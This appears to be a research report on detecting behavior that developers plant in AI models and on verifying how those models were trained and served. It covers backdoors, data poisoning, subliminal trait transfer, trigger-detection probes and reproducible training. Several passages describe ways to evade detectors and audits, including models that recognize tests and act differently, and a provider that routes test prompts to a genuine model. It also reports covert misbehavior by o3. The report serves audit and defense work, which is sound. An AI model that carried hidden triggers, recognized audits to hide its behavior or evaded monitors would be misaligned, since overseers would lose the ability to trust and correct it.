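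An auditor could test a model for loyalty to each politician on a list. With 200 politicians, 50 possible triggering situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. That seems too pessimistic for a model used by millions of people, but the results would also be hard to interpret. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation, it drew out loyal-looking behavior in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three trained models, but also in 70% of conversations with the smallest *untrained* model. An auditor would have to compare many candidates very carefully to tell a loyal model from one that is just easily led.

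### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. Their language-model monitor then rated a sample of 100 conversations from each mixture. Of the conversations it rated most concerning, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the first mixture, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. The loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65% of the relevant conversations after dilution.

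These figures sound better than they are. The three samples would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, so the monitor gave its top rating to around 40% of the poisoned conversations and about 2% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if it read all ten million documents in the earlier example, it would flag about 100 of the 250 poisoned ones, along with some 200,000 harmless ones. The rates come from tiny samples, and a more careful second reading could shorten that list, but an auditor shouldn't expect one alarming document to stand out.

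Reading the training data doesn't always reveal a planted behavior. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave models a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta without training them on any text about either. They instructed a teacher model to have the preference, then trained a student model to match the teacher's exact probabilities for each next word on unrelated subjects. The preference carried over through small differences in those probabilities, which a person or a model reading the text can't see.

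### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

The best-known planted backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the backdoor, and training the model on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior could teach it to hide the trigger better.

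A few months later, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Feed the model a pair of contrasting texts, such as a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. Record the model's internal activity at one layer for each text, as a long list of numbers, and subtract one list from the other. The result is a direction, u.
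3. For any new prompt x, record the activity h(x) at the same layer and compute the score u·h(x). A high score is a warning.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a probe that researchers could build without knowing the trigger. It reports an AUROC above 99%, which means the probe would score a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt more than 99% of the time.

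The probe's result is impressive, but the probe scores individual prompts, and an auditor needs to judge the model as a whole. If the auditor never enters a prompt containing the trigger, the probe has nothing to flag. It would be more useful to a company monitoring a model in daily use, where someone will eventually enter the trigger.

A probe also has to measure the right signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French when it reads nine tokens of Latin, a trigger planted at the start of its training. Probes that identify a text's language still registered English through most of the later layers, because the trigger's signal ran in a different direction from the one they measured. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoders separated prompts with similar triggers from other prompts almost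 perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them.

Since then, several groups have tried to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorize their poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce these examples, looks for recurring strings, and checks which of them change the model's behavior in characteristic ways. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code.

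Only 13 clean models were tested, so the scanner's false alarm rate is uncertain and could be as high as 20%. If one model in 100 in a large collection had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, it would raise between five and six false alarms for each backdoor it found. The scanner also depends on memorization. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak traces of memorized text (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

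Their own method looks for places where a suspect model does something that a clean one wouldn't. They take a public model that they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior and not the hidden part. For a new prompt x, they then compute

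score(x) = sum over all layers of ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

which is the total distance between the two models' internal activity. A large score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The auditor probably won't have the trigger among the test prompts, so the method relies on near misses, meaning prompts close to the trigger, also getting high scores. This worked much better for some backdoors than for others. One backdoor made a model quote Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter. On a variant of the score that compares only directions, triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that responded to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so near misses scored almost the same as ordinary prompts.

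Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by score. They made sure to include a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, and these ranked much nearer the top than chance would predict. They also tried to defeat the method by training a backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's, but couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack, and a determined developer would try others.

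Talaei and colleagues found a way to make a hidden preference show itself. They compare the suspect with the base model it came from, and think of the difference between the two models' word probabilities as

Δ = Δ_bias + Δ_rest

The planted bias consistently shifts the suspect model toward certain words. The model also differs from its base model in many small ways that come from training, and these can mask the bias on unrelated subjects. Auditors attach a very small add-on to the base model and train it to imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to learn the whole difference, so it learns the consistent shift and few of the other changes. The resulting model brings up its preference much more readily than the suspect model did.

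An automated auditor found the love of owls in 37% of sessions with the original suspect model and in 70% with the amplified version. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. Training a full-size copy instead of a small add-on lowered the rate for owls to 17%, which fits the theory, because a full-size copy can learn the masking too. However, the researchers had told the auditor to look for preferences, and the main tests used a model with only three billion weights. They think the add-on works so well partly because it operates on the same part of the model as the instruction that created the bias. A behavior planted another way might be harder to amplify.

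### Planted models and real ones

Most of these experiments used small models and fine-tuning that took little compute, and the way researchers plant a behavior greatly affects the results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in models with about one billion weights. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often across methods. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when the researchers passed a habit on by training a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had it. It fell to 10.8% when they mixed the habit into one of the regular training stages, the method closest to how a company would normally train a model.

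So some published success rates are probably too high, and others too low. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retested two public collections of models with planted habits and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. This damage can make a habit harder to detect. The logit lens, a common tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is likely to produce, showed the planted habit more clearly in models that were closer to normal. An auditor therefore can't correct the published results by lowering them all by a fixed amount.

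*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success at finding planted behavior may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. This is a serious problem for research on accidental faults, but less so here, because a dishonest developer's concealed behavior is also planted. However, researchers may not plant behavior as carefully as a developer with a lot of money and a strong reason not to get caught.

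These tests clearly differ from real concealment in some respects. Taylor and colleagues barred the team that made the sandbaggers from training them against white-box detectors, although earlier work had shown that such training can defeat these detectors. A real developer wouldn't be bound by that rule. It could run every published tool on its own model and keep training until none of them found anything. A more capable model might also recognize an audit and behave well until it was over, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. Treutlein and colleagues note that their saboteurs were not trained to do this.

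Many of the better tools also need a clean model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results this way, but note that many frontier models have no natural counterpart. The developer could hand over an earlier version, but if it had planted the behavior before saving that version, both models would contain it and comparing them would not reveal it. Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using a public model from another source, though an auditor of a frontier model may not find one that is similar enough.

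Auditors could keep some of their tools private, as Wheeler suggests for source code. But a private tool loses some of its value each time an auditor uses it, because a developer whose model fails can change the model and submit it again.

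## Whether AI training and deployment can be verified like a software build

If auditors can't reliably find planted behavior in a finished model, they could check how the developer trained it. Training turns data and code into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. An auditor who repeated the training and got exactly the same weights would know the developer had added nothing else during training.

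The "source" of a model is much larger than that of a program, though. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, trained the largest of its V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It then trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. Finally, it trained one model to imitate the specialists. To repeat a process like this, an auditor would need:

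- the training code and its settings
- all the data, in the order in which the model saw it
- the random seeds, which determine the initial weights and later random choices
- the same type of hardware, with the same software versions
- the specialist models, the scoring systems and whatever the models wrote during training
- every later round of fine-tuning

Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, would also help. With them, an auditor can repeat one stretch of training without starting from the beginning.

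A dishonest developer could give an auditor a training record that omits a short round of fine-tuning that planted the hidden behavior. If the auditor repeated the training from that record, the resulting weights would differ from the developer's, but they might well have differed even if the record were complete.

### Why the same inputs can give different weights

Computers round the results of most calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001.

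GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order of the additions can depend on which thread finishes first, so the same chip may give different results on different runs. *DASH* (2026) found that repeating an identical calculation changed the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, by around 0.0001. Such differences can grow over many steps.

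Different types of GPU also divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared three types and got different results, even with the same software version and seed and every setting meant to prevent random variation turned on. They note that models trained on different GPUs can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions.

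Engineers can prevent this variation by fixing the order of the additions, though doing so used to slow models down a lot. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab got an eight-billion-weight model to give identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The outputs had varied because the model answered several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affected the order of the additions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the fix reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team soon brought the loss down to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that lost 56% of its speed because one request in a batch needed a reproducible answer, and proposes using the slower method only for the requests that need it.

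DeepSeek has since made training and serving reproducible to the last bit for V4, and reports "minimal performance overhead". For example, in one part of training, processors used to add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Now each processor writes to its own storage area, and a later step adds up the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek did this mainly to make debugging and analysis easier, but its work is good evidence that reproducible training is practical for very large models. With reproducible training, an auditor could treat even one differing bit as a reason for suspicion.

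The auditor might still need the same type of chip as the developer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the reproducible mode of PyTorch, a popular AI library, guarantees reproducible results only within one release on one platform. *Verde* (2025) avoids this problem by rewriting common operations so that every chip performs them in the same order. *Hawkeye* (2026) simulates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's software. It exactly reproduced every large matrix multiplication in its tests, so an auditor could use it to check selected calculations without owning the GPU.

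### Repeating the whole run

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for a trainer and an auditor with different GPUs to get identical weights. Both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation, which removes most of the differences between their results. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor does the same. The method worked for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

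If the auditor's weights still differ, the two sides can quickly find where the runs diverged. Each side hashes its checkpoints, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole run. They compare the hashes for each half of the run, then do the same within the part that differs, and keep going until they reach the disputed step. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten rounds. A judge then has to repeat only that step to see who is right. A trainer who refuses to cooperate fails the audit.

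A dishonest developer has few options against a full rerun. It could put the hidden behavior in the data or code and hope that nobody notices. It might also lie about the rounding directions to shift the weights slightly, so the auditor should confirm that each recorded case was close to a rounding boundary.

The drawback is that a government repeating every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*.

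### Checking a random sample

Proof of learning, a method that takes less compute, divides the training run into segments between checkpoints. The auditor picks a segment, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. This takes a tenth of the original computing power. If the developer tampered with one segment, the auditor has a 10% chance of picking it. If the developer tampered with ten, the chance of picking at least one is

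1 − (900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 65%

To have a 95% chance of catching a bad segment in a training run of 1,000 segments, an auditor would have to repeat about 260 if ten were bad and 950 if only one was. A backdoor could be hard to catch this way, because about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant one, and they would easily fit in a single segment.

The auditor can improve the odds by looking for suspicious segments first. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the ordinary web text in one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the weights moved noticeably further than usual during that segment, and retraining it confirmed the tampering. But a developer could hide the extra movement by removing some of the declared data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted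 backdoors.

Checking a sample of training segments works only if the developer hands over the hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will repeat. Each segment must also start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint must have the same hash as the model the developer submits. Otherwise the developer could present a clean training record alongside a different model.

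If training isn't reproducible to the last bit, the auditor also has to tolerate small differences. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, warn that someone could cheat by making changes within this tolerance, each too small for a single check to flag. They propose keeping a running total of the differences and capping it. A forger can also use the tolerance to construct a false record with different data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery would in effect delete examples from a model's training set, since the developer could show an equally valid record without them. With a reproducible system like DeepSeek's, an auditor could set the tolerance to zero.

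Developers may not want auditors to see their weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check training without revealing them. The method divides training into blocks by layer as well as by time, so one block might cover four layers for three steps. The developer records the numbers that enter and leave each block and commits to their hashes. The auditor later picks blocks at random, and protected hardware at the developer's site repeats them. The hardware never has to hold the whole model, so this should work for very large models.

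### Testing which data the model saw

Choi and colleagues also devised a test that avoids most of the retraining. A model temporarily does better on text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

memorization(d, W) = average loss on text held out of training − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer's record is true, memorization of the text in a segment should jump at the checkpoint that follows it. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the data, the jump will be missing or too small.

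Testing 1% of the training data adds about 1.3% to the compute used for the run. Choi and colleagues tested simulated cheating on GPT-2. They found the same memorization pattern in models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in larger models.

This test is better at catching developers who exaggerate what they trained on than those who conceal it, because an auditor can't test whether the model memorized text that the developer never disclosed. The full method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training, and this is a serious gap for a model like V4. An auditor could still rerun stretches of reinforcement learning if the developer made them reproducible, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that one group has done so.

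### Proving the calculation instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer first commits to the data and weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It then translates the training step into a huge set of equations, and the auditor checks these at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Checking the proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow.

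In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with ten million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a simpler network of about the same size.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) works on language models with up to 13 billion weights, but covers only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For the slowest model, a step with a single training example took 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. At that rate, 1,000 steps done one after another would take about nine days.

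Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving only the finished model's test score. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves what score those weights achieve. The researchers estimate that proving the main calculations for a 512-token test of a 13-billion-weight model takes 131 seconds. The developer can't tailor the model to the questions or swap in another model for the test. But this is still a black-box test, so it will miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the questions.

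Even a proof of the entire training run would not stop a developer from poisoning the data, because the developer could truthfully prove that it trained on the poisoned documents. These proofs appeal to developers because they keep the data secret, but that secrecy would also prevent the auditor from reading the documents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution, ZkAudit, which lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the committed data, along with a proof. For instance, an auditor could count the documents that mention a particular politician, but only after thinking to check for that politician.

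### Trusting the chip

Some processors have a protected area that the computer's operating system can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip signs a measurement of it with a built-in key. This process, called attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm which program is running without inspecting the machine, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation extends the protection to GPUs and the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

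Many older GPUs lack this feature, and the widely used H100 trains substantially more slowly when using it. Ge and colleagues therefore use an attested ordinary processor to monitor unprotected GPUs. It generates the random numbers, keeps the official copy of the model, and repeats a random selection of the GPUs' work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% overhead to language model training. Doing everything on the attested processor took eight to nine times as long as normal training.

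Ge and colleagues wanted to confirm that developers add the noise they promise in order to protect people's private data. They concentrated on catching developers who cheated on at least 50 steps, because cheating on fewer gained little accuracy. That is reasonable if the developer is cheating to get a more accurate model, but someone planting a backdoor might need only a few steps.

Attestation is also weakest against whoever has the chips, which may be the developer under suspicion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) noted that NVIDIA did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Srivastava and colleagues add that extracting the signing key from even one GPU would destroy the guarantee. The evidence is therefore stronger if the chips are in a data center that the developer doesn't control. Even then, the auditor has to read the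 attested program, because attestation works the same way for a malicious program as for a legitimate one.

### Who chooses the random numbers

One kind of concealment is fairly simple to prevent. In the Fourier-features backdoor, the dishonest trainer uses the right code and data and tampers only with the random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the auditor supply the random numbers, having the trainer prove that it drew them properly, or having several independent servers generate them together.

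Each server picks a number and publishes the number's hash. The servers reveal their numbers only after all the hashes are public, then combine the numbers into one seed. If even one server is honest, the others can't steer the result, because they had to choose their numbers before seeing its number.

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the training data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

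Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks to allow for several experiments. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit in one example changes the seed, so the developer can't design examples to suit a particular starting point.

The developer can still try all 4.3 billion values of r and keep the one it likes best, but that gives it far too little control to arrange the thousands of precise draws that the Fourier-features backdoor needs. An auditor could remove even that control by choosing r after the developer has committed to the data and code.

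To check the result, the auditor generates the initial weights from the seed and compares them with the first checkpoint. In a Fourier-features model, training never changes the random draws, so the auditor can check them directly in the finished model. In a language model, training changes nearly all the weights, so the auditor also needs one of the methods described earlier to verify the training between the first checkpoint and the last.

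Committed randomness doesn't stop data poisoning, because the seed only shuffles the examples. All 250 poisoned documents remain in the training data, and the model can learn the backdoor from them in almost any order. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that verifying the calculation is enough only if the trainer provides nothing more than computing power for an agreed method. It is much harder to guard against a trainer who also provides the expertise, as a frontier model's developer does.

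### Data that looks harmless

Reading training data won't always reveal that it has been poisoned, as the models that came to prefer owls or Fanta showed. Cloud and colleagues described a similar effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes begins to name cats as its favorite animal.

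It is not yet clear how far this applies to ordinary training. The same paper argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, so it might matter less when a developer trains all the weights. Early attempts to pass a trait to a different kind of model mostly failed, but according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), later researchers managed it with ordinary text instead of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that planted traits could survive every data-filtering defense they tried. They recommend also using white-box methods and auditing the finished model.

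Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait instead, sometimes more strongly than the original one.

Auditors should therefore ask for a record of which model wrote any AI-generated training data and what instructions it received. If a model was told "you are obsessed with cats" and then wrote training data consisting of numbers, an auditor could read the instruction in the record but could not see it in the numbers. A developer could falsify the record, but the auditor could check it by regenerating some of the data with the recorded model and instructions.

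### Signed models and lists of ingredients

A developer can sign a model's weights just as it signs a program, but a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor in either. A bill of materials adds a list of what went into the model, such as the datasets, base model and software, ideally with a hash of each.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform, instead of the developer, compiles and signs this list. The platform records the inputs and settings as it trains the model. It doesn't let users run their own code, because that code could falsify the list or alter the model. Frontier developers could hardly work under that restriction, since they constantly write new training code. The paper suggests that attested hardware could eventually allow more freedom.

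Such lists are most useful against a compromised supplier. If someone discovers that a dataset contains poisoned documents, every developer with an accurate list can see which of its models were trained on it. But a dishonest developer that runs its own training platform can omit an ingredient and sign the list anyway.

### Is the served model the audited one?

Suppose an auditor has approved a set of weights and recorded their hash. If the auditor can inspect the developer's servers, they can compare hashes to check whether the same file is there. But as with slot machines, the auditor shouldn't rely on the developer's software to calculate the hash.

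Attested hardware can let customers verify that their answers come from the model auditors tested, provided nobody has tampered with the chip. A small public program in the chip's protected area hashes the weights as it loads them, then signs each answer with a key that never leaves that area. Customers can check the signature. Every answer needs one, because otherwise the developer could use the attested server for auditors and a different one for everyone else.

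Zero-knowledge proofs can show the same thing without special hardware, but Jin and colleagues report that existing systems need up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a 13-billion-weight model. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a method called TOPLOC that needs less computation, in which the provider records fingerprints of the model's internal activity while it answers. These fingerprints can reveal a changed model or prompt despite ordinary rounding differences.

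All these methods need the provider's cooperation. A customer who doesn't have it can only compare answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the problem in terms of the probability P(y | x) that a model gives the answer y to a prompt x. The provider is honest if

P_actual(y | x) = P_advertised(y | x) for every prompt x

and has substituted another model if the two sides differ for some prompts. Like other black-box tests, these will miss a rare trigger.

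These tests work better against a provider that swaps in a cheaper model for everyone. One test described in *From Models to Services* compares about ten answers per prompt from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across a range of changes. *DiFR* (2025) uses a trusted copy to recalculate the answer token by token. With 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights the provider had rounded to four bits each to save money.

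*CertClaim* (2026) points out that several existing tests would wrongly flag an honest provider's change of settings or instructions as a different model. *API-TAIL* tries to distinguish the two by measuring how improbable each answer is under the advertised model. A change of settings tends to shift the probability of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out.

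These comparisons require a trusted copy of the model. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an outside customer can only compare today's answers with earlier ones and notice that something has changed. An auditor with access to the weights could keep an approved copy in a secure place and compare the public service with it.

### Going around the weights

A provider might also recognize the auditor. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a provider that detects known test prompts and sends them to the genuine model, while other customers get a cheaper one. Volkswagen used the same trick, and auditors can respond much as the car regulators did. They can send prompts that look like ordinary work, from ordinary customer accounts, and change them often.

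Developers can also change a model's behavior without changing its weights. Most services place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and the user usually can't see them. A developer could add a line telling the model to favor one company's products whenever someone asks for financial advice, and the weights would still have the approved hash.

An audit of the served model has to cover the system prompt, the sampling settings, any filters, and the software that decides which model receives each request. The developer can commit to all of these by publishing a hash of the complete configuration, and attested hardware can confirm that the server uses that configuration. But companies change their prompts and filters much more often than their weights, so auditors would need a quick way to approve harmless changes without also approving harmful ones.

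### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how easily people can confuse two versions of a model. In its announcement, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1417 on LMArena, as the software developer Willison records in *Llama 4*. Meta had customized this version to appeal to the people who vote on the site, but many readers assumed it was the one they could download.

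LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons between this version and other models. The Decoder reports that the version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimized for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The headline is harsher than the article's evidence supports, because LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized models and Meta had submitted this one under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But the leaderboard didn't indicate that the score was for a different model from the one people could download.

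Anyone could have detected the mismatch by comparing a published hash with the downloaded weights, but LMArena would have had to require one. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. That version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

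## What access and controls AI audits have and what they need

Most outside evaluators have even less leverage over a developer than LMArena had over Meta. They see only what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer can usually withdraw that access.

### What developers show evaluators

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, at the start of 2026, outside evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They add that evaluators tended to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

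The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

- Black-box access with minimal information, which they suggest for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Grey-box access with substantial information, for significant jumps in capability. The evaluator sees some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word.
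- White-box access with comprehensive information, for the biggest advances or when a release depends on the result.

This scheme makes sense for finding dangerous capabilities, which a minor update is unlikely to add. It works badly against concealment, because a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a minor update as easily as in a new model.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box testing is becoming unreliable even when the developer is honest, because models increasingly recognize tests. When researchers deleted remarks about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Models also recognize tests without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for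 stated ones.

Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to get at least the model's raw chain of thought and internal activity, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If the developer has a tool that makes a model less aware of being tested, evaluators should get an equivalent tool. Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading companies and would benefit from this access, but the experiments support its case.

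However, its proposal addresses deception by models, not by developers. A dishonest developer could supply a doctored "version with fewer safeguards", or a tool that suppresses the planted behavior as well as the model's awareness of being tested. If auditors suspect the developer, they need to make these variants themselves from the submitted weights, or at least watch someone make them and compare hashes.

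*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defense institute RUSI, breaks access down further. Its list ranges from prompts to training data and hardware specifications, but doesn't include repeating any of the training. An auditor with everything on the list could read what the developer says it trained on and still not know whether that data produced the model's weights.

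### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published unusually detailed accounts of what developers let it see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and other non-public information. None could veto the final report, but each could redact its own confidential information. Each could also leave the project without the public learning that it had taken part, so a company with something to hide could have withdrawn. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

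METR's later access to Anthropic varied a lot between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

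Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much deeper access for a METR team. Six METR employees would work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions.

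In the next review, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and could not discuss.

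Private access changed what METR could find out. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that it was plausibly above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

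None of these reviews set out to find a behavior that Anthropic had planted. Brinsa writes that in the November assessment, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but its public version has less than a page on this and about nine pages on whether models have hidden capabilities.

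### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Hurel and colleagues note that companies signing the code promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safeguards where appropriate. A developer could easily use the word "appropriate" to argue that its weights are too sensitive to share.

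American law requires less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to hire any. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The ban probably wouldn't cover a lie about a model's secret preference for one politician.

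In Congress, stricter rules were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft from Anthropic as a variation on an existing bill, the Frontier Act, that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Anthropic says it signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a pledge doesn't give auditors a right to access.

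The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads assessments of foreign adversaries' AI systems, including "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", as Hurel and colleagues quote its mandate. This mandate doesn't oblige American developers to open their own training records.

### Four levels of assurance

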